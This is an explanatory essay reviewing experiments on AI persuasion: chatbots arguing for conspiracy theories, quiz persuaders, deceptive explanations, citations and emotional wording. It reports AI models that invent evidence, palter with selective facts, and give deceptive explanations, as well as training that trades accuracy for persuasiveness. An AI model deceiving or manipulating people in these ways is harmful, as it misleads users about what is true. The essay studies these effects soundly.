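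For the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the average rise in belief fell by roughly two thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was told to promote a theory, it didn't do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Even when the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of standard GPT-4o's. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment and didn't preregister the third, but differences between the samples are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

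This result fits the argument for a truth advantage quite well. Once the AI stopped inventing evidence, it had worse reasons to offer for false claims, and those claims persuaded people less. The advantage came from the restriction on the AI, since participants were no better at spotting invented evidence than before.

Even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, it raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third. An AI can mislead with accurate claims by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering.

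OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, needed no special instruction to be accurate. When instructed to argue for the theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points on average. So developers can build a model that favours the truth, but the other three models followed the instruction to argue for the theories in most cases.

### Quiz questions with money at stake

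In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people both for persuading and for being right, because people may be careless about the truth when nothing depends on it. Their first study had 1,242 American participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, which was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions were ordinary trivia, some paired the right answer with a fictitious one (did the Incans or the "Shiamesh" lack a written language?), and some asked for forecasts, such as the temperature in New York two weeks later.

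For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards either the right answer or the wrong one. Every participant received £5. The 50 most persuasive humans, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had faced a persuader, and the 25 most accurate who had worked alone each received another £10. Quiz takers who accepted a wrong answer therefore reduced their own chance of a bonus.

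Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Most of this apparent advantage for true claims existed before anyone started persuading. People who worked alone already got 70.2% of the questions right, so a persuader arguing for the right answer was often recommending what the quiz taker would have chosen anyway.

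Accuracy scores allow a fairer comparison, and the signal detection formulas work with them. H is how often people chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it, and F is how often they chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it.

| | Correct when steered towards the right answer | Correct when steered towards the wrong answer | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (no steering) | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0 |
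| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

Both kinds of persuader barely changed quiz takers' ability to tell when the persuader was right. They did change how readily quiz takers accepted what they were told, and Claude had the larger effect. Quiz takers went along with Claude more often whether it was right or wrong. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, but Costello and colleagues found something similar among individuals. People who said they trusted AI moved further than others in whichever direction the AI argued.

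Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for incorrect ones. Easy questions account for the larger loss, because people have little room to improve on questions they would have got right anyway. When Liu and colleagues left out 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, the gain became 15.3 points and the loss 10.9. An experimenter could therefore make true or false claims look more persuasive by changing the difficulty of the quiz.

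A second study, with 559 people, used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies. People scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek steered them towards the right answer and 57.8% when it steered them towards the wrong one. By the same formulas, d' fell from about 1.4 to 1.2, so DeepSeek seems to have had a slight truth disadvantage. Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study, on the types of question common to both studies. DeepSeek was no better than the humans at leading people to right answers but was better at leading them to wrong ones (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude, which beat the humans in both directions, because the humans came from a different study.

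### When people catch a false claim

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of easy questions by using 30 on which people do no better than guessing, mostly about physics and probability. One is whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants answered all 30 questions, said how confident they were, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI, that argued for an assigned answer.

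Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record did not indicate whether it was right. In these conversations, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. This advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were initially 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points among people who were initially 90% confident.

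Nearly all the advantage came from people who were confidently right and kept their answers. Confidence did much less to stop people who were wrong from changing theirs. In one experiment, some participants saw only the AI's recommended answer, with no conversation, and among them true claims had no advantage. This supports Mercier's view that discussion helps people judge, at least when they know enough to notice that something is wrong. Such people are probably not the ones who most need a chatbot's advice. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

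AI systems may also argue more persuasively for true claims because they already believe them. The right answer to a physics puzzle, for example, is usually the one the AI would give if nobody told it what to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, AI debaters were more persuasive when arguing in line with their prior beliefs. If this is the reason, true claims would lose their advantage wherever the model is mistaken.

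Lying seemed to be harder for human advisers than for the AI. In the final round of one experiment, humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The drop was larger for humans, but that difference could be due to chance. Humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer after choosing the right one themselves.

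Jones and colleagues also tested something close to Stafford's claim that people will learn to distrust unreliable models. Some participants had an AI adviser that was right in each of the first four conversations, and others had one that was wrong in all four. In the fifth conversation, the AI argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident in. When participants had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, the reliable adviser talked 67% of them out of their own answer in the fifth, and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

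The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues didn't see the correct answers until the end either, yet they became warier. When Claude argued for wrong answers, its success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, and DeepSeek's fell by 1.3. Neither model's success with right answers fell detectably, and human persuaders showed no decline with right or wrong answers. This is probably because the quiz takers knew many of the answers and could tell when the AI was wrong. After someone had kept a right answer with at least 80% confidence despite Claude's arguments against it, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before.

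Stafford's reply therefore seems right where people already know a lot or soon learn the truth. The poor sleeper may do neither. Someone who takes a useless supplement and happens to sleep well gets misleading feedback.

### Believing a claim and finding it justified

None of these experiments asked people directly whether the evidence supported the claim. Costello and colleagues measured how likely people thought a theory was. Someone whose rating rises from 50 to 64 after reading about a nonexistent official document that would prove the theory may be reasoning well, because the document would be good evidence if it existed. Their mistake is believing that it exists. A belief rating can't distinguish this failure to judge the source from a failure to judge what the evidence would support.

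Participants' ratings of the AI come closer to a judgement of justification. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). They also said the AI promoting the theories gave them more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10) and was more collaborative than the AI debunking them. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it debunked one. Ratings of standard GPT-4o followed the same pattern, although the difference in trust could have been due to chance.

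People were, if anything, more impressed by the AI's arguments for the false theories than by its arguments against them. But they had chosen theories they found half plausible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them, while the promoting AI could agree with them. It is also reasonable to call an argument "strong" if its evidence, though invented, would be decisive if real.

People's choice of answer in a quiz reveals even less about what they think of the reasons. Someone who has no idea which of two options is right loses nothing by taking the adviser's suggestion. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row, and who had seen the correct answers, rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. They still adopted its answer 61% of the time on the last question, which they had known very little about.

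People's willingness to repeat a claim in public may be a better indication of whether they think it is well supported. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. Participants didn't publish the posts. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

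People may have believed the theories more without thinking the evidence was good enough to pass on. They may also have worried about looking foolish. The second explanation has some support, because the gap between debunking and promoting was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's position.

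## Facts, explanations and citations as apparent support

Few people can check a chatbot's evidence during a conversation, so they may have to rely on whether the chatbot seems to have any. Apparent support is any feature of a message that looks like justification, such as a statistic, an explanation or a citation, whether or not it bears on the claim. It includes real evidence, such as a sound trial, but also many things that only look like evidence.

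Suppose the chatbot tells the poor sleeper that a third of adults sleep badly. The figure may be true, and it makes the message sound well researched. But a third of adults would sleep badly whether or not the supplement worked, so the statistic has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the supplement works. The same statistic would be excellent evidence that insomnia is common, so a reader can't judge a number as evidence without asking what claim it is meant to support.

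Citations can fail in a similar way. The chatbot might link to a real journal article that doesn't support its claim, because the study tested the supplement for side effects and never measured anyone's sleep. A trial that tested twice the recommended dose is harder to judge. It gives the claim some support, but even a reader who opens the link may not know how much.

An explanation can also restate the claim in different words. "It helps you sleep because of its natural sleep-promoting properties" is phrased as a reason but adds nothing to the claim. Molière mocked this in *The Imaginary Invalid*, where a would-be doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". "Because it contains a mild sedative" is a better explanation because it adds a claim that could turn out to be false.

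### Reasons that add nothing

The best-known evidence that people respond to statements that only look like reasons comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

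| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Agreed to a large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one when someone asked for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. They concluded that people follow a familiar script when little is at stake, and consider the content of the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

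Popular accounts tend to leave out the large favours. The statistician Andrew Gelman's *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) discusses a business book that cites the experiment as proof of the power of the word "because". The citation is real, but it doesn't support that claim. Across small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the content of the reason did matter. Gelman suggests that people who repeat the story are themselves responding to signals like "Harvard" and "peer review" without looking at the data.

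The data are also thin. The striking result for small favours is the difference between 9 people out of 15 and 14 out of 15. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes ran similar experiments at photocopiers. People complied less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", and the original pattern did not reappear. Folkes used different wording, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is plausible. In any case, someone can let a stranger make five copies without thinking that the stranger has given a good reason.

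Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a diet app. Participants used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. It gave ten people real explanations, ten people empty ones ("We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm") and ten people none. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

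These groups are tiny, and the empty explanations did have some content. One was that users would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise of the best result is a new claim, and several people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several. In one experiment, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In another, they made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people using an image-classification system underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A likely reason for the difference is that people can look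 at a picture and see that an explanation of it is poor, while users of the diet app could not see what its algorithm did.

### More claims, more persuasion

A chatbot arguing about politics can produce facts to support its claims as fast as anyone can read them. The largest study of how this affects persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which covers 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The researchers told each model to persuade the participant using one of eight approaches, chosen at random. AI models then counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations and rated the accuracy of each. On a sample of claims, these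 ratings correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Post-training, meaning any training after a model has learned to predict text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the participant's mind the most. Among the open-source models, this method raised the average effect of a conversation from 7.3 points to about 9.6.

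The models' instructions changed how persuasive they were by up to 27%. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some more sophisticated psychological strategies, including reframing the issue in terms of the participant's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

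The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference in persuasiveness. Approaches that produced more claims persuaded more, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Across all the chatbot versions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, although it was not instructed to favour false claims.

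GPT-4o persuaded people more when nearly four in ten of its claims were wrong. An audience that could spot weak claims should have trusted it less and been harder to persuade. This is good evidence that a large number of claims can make up for their low quality.

This doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, and a model that makes many more claims usually makes a larger number of accurate ones too. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Multiplying their averages shows roughly what the audience would receive in each conversation.

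| | Average chatbot in the study | Chatbot built for maximum persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims (calculated) | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.8 |

A reader who ignored every false claim would still get more than three times as many true ones from the maximally persuasive chatbot. These results could therefore mean that audiences respond to true facts and don't penalise errors, or that they respond to the number of claims, true or false. The later experiments with elite debaters favour the second explanation, because the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well there than the total number of claims.

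Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether making things up helps. They found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasive power once they controlled for the total number of claims, so made-up claims seem to help a persuader mainly by increasing that number.

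Hause Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly in election experiments that also appeared in December 2025. Their chatbots argued for political candidates and persuaded people far less when told not to use facts, which suggests that the facts mattered. But a chatbot without facts loses both good and bad evidence and probably sounds evasive, so the drop doesn't show whether voters weighed the facts or were just impressed that the chatbot offered some.

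The accuracy checks by Hackenburg and colleagues again did not assess relevance, so the statement that a third of adults sleep badly would have counted as an accurate claim in favor of the supplement.

### Explanations for wrong verdicts

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a reason from the effect of being told what to think, which counting claims can't do. Some people received a bare verdict ("This is false") and others a verdict with an explanation ("This is false because..."). In the news headline part of the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 true or false headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they read the AI's feedback, which was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, and could then change their rating. GPT-3, an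 old model by current standards, wrote all the explanations.

Even without an explanation, wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the change came from the verdict itself. The comparison is fair because the verdicts were equally wrong and only the explanation differed.

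The paper's main result is that deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is less convincing because Danry and colleagues had not preregistered it, and because it counts the size of the change in either direction. Someone who already suspects that a headline is false can change their rating much more when a deceptive AI disagrees than when an honest AI agrees. The same problem made wrong answers look more persuasive on easy quiz questions. Deceptive explanations may be better written or more surprising than honest ones, but they would change ratings more even if they weren't.

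Danry and colleagues also classified the explanations as logically valid or invalid. An explanation was valid if the verdict had to be true whenever the explanation was. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that some readers noticed when the verdict did not follow from the explanation, and they recommend teaching people to spot this.

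The result for true headlines doesn't fit this interpretation. The deceptive AI argued that these headlines were false, so readers who saw through an invalid argument should have believed the headline more. Belief was instead an estimated 0.31 points lower, which could be due to chance. At face value, belief was lower after invalid explanations whichever way the AI argued. The experiment also used only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation for each, so the valid and invalid explanations may have differed in persuasiveness for reasons unrelated to logic.

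People who did well on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers weren't detectably less likely to be misled by the deceptive explanations. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, though some of the high ratings may have come from overconfident people.

### Citations that few people open

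Readers can think about whether an explanation makes sense without looking outside the message, but they usually can't judge a citation that way. Chatbots now attach citations to many of their answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Some saw the answers without references, and others saw them with links that were randomly either valid or invalid (made up or broken, for example). People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. References increased trust, and invalid ones increased it as much as valid ones.

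The wording of the answers didn't depend on the references, so people weren't necessarily wrong to believe an answer with a broken link, but they were wrong to treat the link as a reason to believe it. The effect also varied by topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI.

Li and Aral also told some people what percentage of users had found an answer helpful. Although the percentages were random, people trusted answers with high percentages more than answers with low ones. A short explanation of how AI search works, which mentioned its "high quality web results", had no effect on average trust.

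In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people the citations came from a web search for the answer, and for others they were random links from other people's questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

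According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the paper's regression is less clear. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, so they raised trust by only 0.13 points. With around 100 people in each group, the true effect of random citations could easily be zero.

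Most people can't have noticed that the random links were irrelevant, because the citations appeared as plain numbers and the web address showed only when someone moved the mouse over one. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), so random and relevant citations looked the same in the other 90%. For the checked answers to produce the whole gap in trust between random and relevant citations, their ratings would have had to fall by more than two and a half points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Checking a random citation also didn't detectably lower trust in later answers. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are. Much of the gap is therefore probably noise,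 and the experiment is closer to Li and Aral's result than it first appears.

People who did check gave lower ratings, but this is only a correlation. They may have lost trust because of what they saw, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Ding and colleagues expected the second, on the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Checking here meant glancing at a web address, which can reveal that a link about sleep leads to a page about football, but not that a cited sleep trial never measured sleep.

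People in Li and Aral's experiment could click on the links, and those who saw references clicked more than those who didn't. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six pilot participants quiz answers with a button for viewing the source. After opening the source, participants accepted 58% of the answers whose citation matched and 16% of those whose citation was about something else. This difference is what one would expect of discerning readers, and it is far bigger than any in the larger studies.

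Six people are too few to settle much. Oddly, the overall acceptance rates also imply that participants who didn't open the source accepted about 99% of the answers with mismatched citations and 62% of those with matching ones. They couldn't tell the two apart, so something other than the citations was affecting their choices. The safest conclusion is that people can recognise a glaring mismatch once they look at it.

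### When it is reasonable to rely on appearances

It would be unfair to call all these people careless, because checking takes time. If GPT-4o makes 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation and each takes two minutes to look up, checking them all would take 50 minutes. People also often rely on cues with good results. Someone who trusts a textbook because it has references will usually be right, even without reading any of them.

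Relying on a cue is easiest to justify when the source is usually right. In discussing experimental design, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* makes the related point that people who trust every answer from a nearly perfect model will rarely be misled.

In that 2026 paper's experiment, the researchers controlled how often the model was right, because otherwise every kind of explanation would seem to work well whether or not anyone was evaluating the answers. Similarly, outside the laboratory, a person who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot has learned that trusting it works, but has had little practice at noticing when it shouldn't be trusted.

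People also have more reason to check the support for a claim when a mistake would be serious. Someone choosing between a supplement and a visit to the doctor has more reason to open the link than the people at the photocopier had to examine an excuse for making five copies.

Under Bayes' theorem, a cue justifies this trust only if it appears more often with true claims than with false ones. Suppose human writers cite a source for 60% of their true claims and 10% of their false ones. A citation then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and a reader who gave a claim a 0.30 chance of being true should raise that to 0.72 on seeing one, even without opening it. Now suppose a chatbot attaches a citation to 90% of its claims, whether true or false. The ratio is 1, and the reader should stay at 0.30. The two citations can look identical, so a reader who learned to trust citations by reading human writers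 will wrongly raise their estimate for the chatbot's claim.

A long list of facts is useful evidence that a human writer is right, partly because such a list is laborious to fake and an advocate with a weak case tends to run out of facts. These limits don't apply to a chatbot. Even if it never lies, it can search a huge stock of true statements for 25 that favour its side, and could often find 25 for the other side too. The length of its list is therefore very weak evidence of which side is right.

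Training can weaken the link further. Accuracy fell when the reward model selected replies for their effect on opinion. But when Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained open-source models to imitate successful conversations from an earlier experiment, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points and persuasiveness didn't detectably change. A developer could also make citations informative again by having the system add one only after confirming that the source supports the sentence. The poor sleeper could then reasonably trust a citation without opening it, but would need to know that this chatbot worked that way and that others might not.

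## Emotional language and belief in unsupported claims

A chatbot can add emotion to a claim as easily as it can add a citation. It could tell a poor sleeper that a supplement may help with insomnia, or that every ruined night is slowly destroying their brain and the supplement could finally save them. The second version contains no more evidence than the first. In the best experiments on belief, which used headlines written by humans, readers found emotional language less believable, contrary to what many researchers expect.

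### Wording, feelings, moods and appeals

Research on emotional persuasion covers at least four things. Emotional language is wording that expresses or invites feeling, such as "destroying" and "save". Felt emotion is the reader's actual reaction, which may be fear, irritation, or nothing at all. Prior mood is how the reader felt before the message arrived. For example, someone who asks about insomnia at four in the morning is probably already in a poor mood. An appeal to emotion offers a feeling as a reason to accept a claim or to act, as in "Your children are worried about you, so you should try the supplement."

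Any of these can occur without the others. "Your children are in the car when you drive to school" contains no emotional words, but it might frighten a tired parent far more than talk of ruined nights. Researchers have often treated them as the same thing. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, point out that earlier misinformation studies failed to separate people's moods from their reactions to what they read.

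### When an emotional appeal is justified

Computer scientists who build tools for detecting bad arguments often class any appeal to emotion as a fallacy. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) object in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* that this isn't always sound, because someone in a burning house is justified in feeling fear. A neighbour who shouts "Get out or you'll burn to death!" is appealing to fear, but is also giving an excellent reason to leave, and warning the person better than a calmer neighbour would.

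Philosophers judge an emotion much as they judge a belief, by whether the person has good grounds for it. Fear of a terrorist attack is justified if it rests on intelligence reports, but a husband's jealousy is unjustified if it rests on a hunch. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026) draws two conditions for a justified emotional appeal from this literature. The premises must justify both the conclusion and the emotion. To meet the second condition, the kind of emotion must fit the situation, its strength must be proportionate to the evidence, and the appeal must be socially acceptable.

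A message can easily meet the second condition and fail the first. Suppose the chatbot says, truthfully, that people who sleep four hours a night have many more car crashes. Some fear is a fitting response, and it gives the poor sleeper a good reason to do something about their sleep. But the fear is not evidence that this supplement works. If the chatbot's only evidence for the supplement is still Dana's story, it hasn't justified buying it.

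Chen and Eger also asked people to judge 1,176 emotional arguments, each paired with background on the situation. Some of the material came from parliamentary and everyday debates. Language models had altered the rest, for example by making an argument more emotional or by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet. Raters' overall verdicts depended most on whether the emotion was proportionate to the evidence and whether the appeal was socially acceptable. They didn't always completely reject an appeal when the background gave the argument no logical support, and they didn't necessarily judge stronger appeals less justified.

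The scores on the separate criteria tended to rise and fall together, so raters may have answered every question from one general impression. Their judgements about what seems justified also can't show whether they are right, just as readers' favourable thoughts can't show that an argument is strong.

### The argument that emotion lowers scrutiny

The usual case for worrying about emotional wording has three premises:

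1. Emotional wording makes readers feel something.
2. Readers who feel something examine the claim less carefully.
3. Readers who examine claims less carefully believe more of the unsupported ones.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information. This correlation between emotional wording and falsehood doesn't show that the wording makes people believe the falsehoods.

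Emotional language only sometimes makes readers feel emotion. When Chen, Greschner and colleagues had language models add emotion to arguments, the text became more emotional in 94% of cases, but in 74% of cases the people checking it saw a different emotion from the intended one. In the main experiment, which included some unaltered arguments, raters reported feeling any emotion for only about half of the arguments.

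The evidence on the second premise is mixed. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review, describes a 2020 study by Cameron Martel and colleagues in which 409 Americans reported their current emotions and then judged true and false headlines. People with stronger emotions of almost any kind believed more of the false headlines and were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Lühring and colleagues tested for the same pattern in 422 people recruited by students in Austria, using 24 news items about Covid-19. Martel and colleagues had found 35 statistically significant associations, but Lühring and colleagues found two in the predicted direction for false news, one for feeling jittery and one for feeling afraid.

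The findings of Lühring and colleagues suggest that the link between mood and gullibility is fragile, and some psychologists have even found that a bad mood makes people more careful. But the Lühring study doesn't clearly refute the link, because participants reported how they had felt over the past few days, not at that moment, and most were left of centre and good at spotting false news.

Correlations between belief in a message and the emotion it arouses are even harder to interpret. PsyPost's *negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* covers a University of Helsinki study that found such a correlation. People may trust a statement because it upsets them, but a statement about a looming disaster also upsets people much more if they believe it.

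Martel and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence and bears mainly on the third premise. They randomly assigned 3,884 people to a prompt to rely on emotion, a prompt to rely on reason, or no prompt. Relying on emotion increased belief in false headlines and reduced discernment. But the researchers directly prompted people to rely on emotion, and emotional wording might not have the same effect.

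The third premise also assumes that readers who don't examine a claim tend to accept it. They have to rely on some cue, and emotional wording could just as well lead them to reject the claim. For example, someone might see "SHOCKING" and scroll past without examining the claim.

### The same claim in emotional and plain words

Most earlier studies compared emotional messages with unemotional messages that made different claims. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead varied the wording of the same claim. They took false stories from fact-checking sites and wrote two versions of each, one plain and one with negative emotional language. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had varied the wording of true and false headlines in this way. The table gives the effect of emotional wording on belief when people saw no fact-check.

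| Experiment | Participants | Headlines | Scale | Change in belief with emotional wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,005 | 3 false | 1 to 5 | −0.33 |
| 1b | 1,002 | 10 false | 1 to 5 | −0.36 |
| 1c | 509 | 16 false | 1 to 6 | −0.35 |
| 1c | 509 | 16 true | 1 to 6 | −0.14 |

In all three experiments, people believed the emotional version of a headline less. In the last one, the drop was 2.5 times larger for false headlines than for true ones. Emotional wording therefore made people less willing to accept headlines in general and also more discerning. By the reported coefficients, the gap between belief in true and false headlines widened from 1.79 points to 2.00. The limits of the scale can't explain the wider gap, because belief in false headlines was already lower and had less room to fall.

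More discernment doesn't always mean more accurate beliefs overall. Each emotional true headline lowered readers' accuracy by 0.14 points, and each emotional false one raised it by 0.35. Overall accuracy therefore falls if true headlines outnumber false ones by more than 2.5 to 1. Phillips and colleagues make the same point without this calculation, and they think most people see more true content than false.

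Experiment 1b tested whether felt emotion was responsible for the drop in belief. In a pretest, the emotional version aroused clearly stronger negative feelings in five of the ten pairs, but not in the other five. Phillips and colleagues write in their discussion that the more evocative pairs drew, if anything, more scepticism, but the coefficients they report show the opposite. The drop in belief was 0.16 points smaller for the evocative pairs, and they calculate that the gap between versions was 66.6% smaller.

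If the coefficients are right, emotional wording lowers belief most when it arouses no feeling, and any feeling it does arouse may partly offset the drop. The scrutiny argument would then still be partly right. People who reported more negative feelings also believed the false claims slightly more, as Martel and colleagues would predict. But there were only five pairs of each kind, and they may have differed in other ways. The pretest was also inconsistent, because it asked how strongly each statement made people feel but told them to judge how much emotion the statement communicated.

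In the first two experiments, some people saw a fact-check before rating the headlines. Fact-checks lowered belief in the emotional versions 41% less than in the plain versions in experiment 1a, and 33% less in experiment 1b. This is more likely because people already doubted the emotional versions, so their ratings had less room to fall, than because emotion protects a false claim from correction. Fact-checks helped most when a false claim was calmly worded, as many false claims from chatbots are.

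The effect also varied widely between claims. Across the 45 claims in the three experiments, it averaged −0.22 points, with a standard deviation between claims of about 0.27. If the effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would increase belief in roughly one claim in five. Phillips and colleagues had too few claims to work out which ones, but a propagandist could find them by testing many headlines.

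Phillips and colleagues analysed 58,358 Community Notes, the corrections and context that users of the social media platform X add to other people's posts. Other users rate how helpful each note is. As the share of negative language in a note rose from about 7% to 60%, the predicted chance of a "helpful" rating fell from 63% to 49%. Positive language showed a similar pattern, although its share varied less from note to note.

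These data are correlational, and angry notes may also be of lower quality. A helpfulness rating also isn't quite a measure of belief. The posts showed the reverse pattern, with more emotional posts getting more likes and retweets, but this is poor evidence that people believe emotional content more.

### Why readers might distrust emotional wording

If misinformation is more emotional than accurate information, readers can reasonably treat emotional wording as a warning sign. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40% of false health claims and 20% of true ones use strongly emotional wording. The wording then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for the claim being true, so a reader who initially gave a claim a 0.30 chance of being true should lower that to about 0.18 after seeing such wording.

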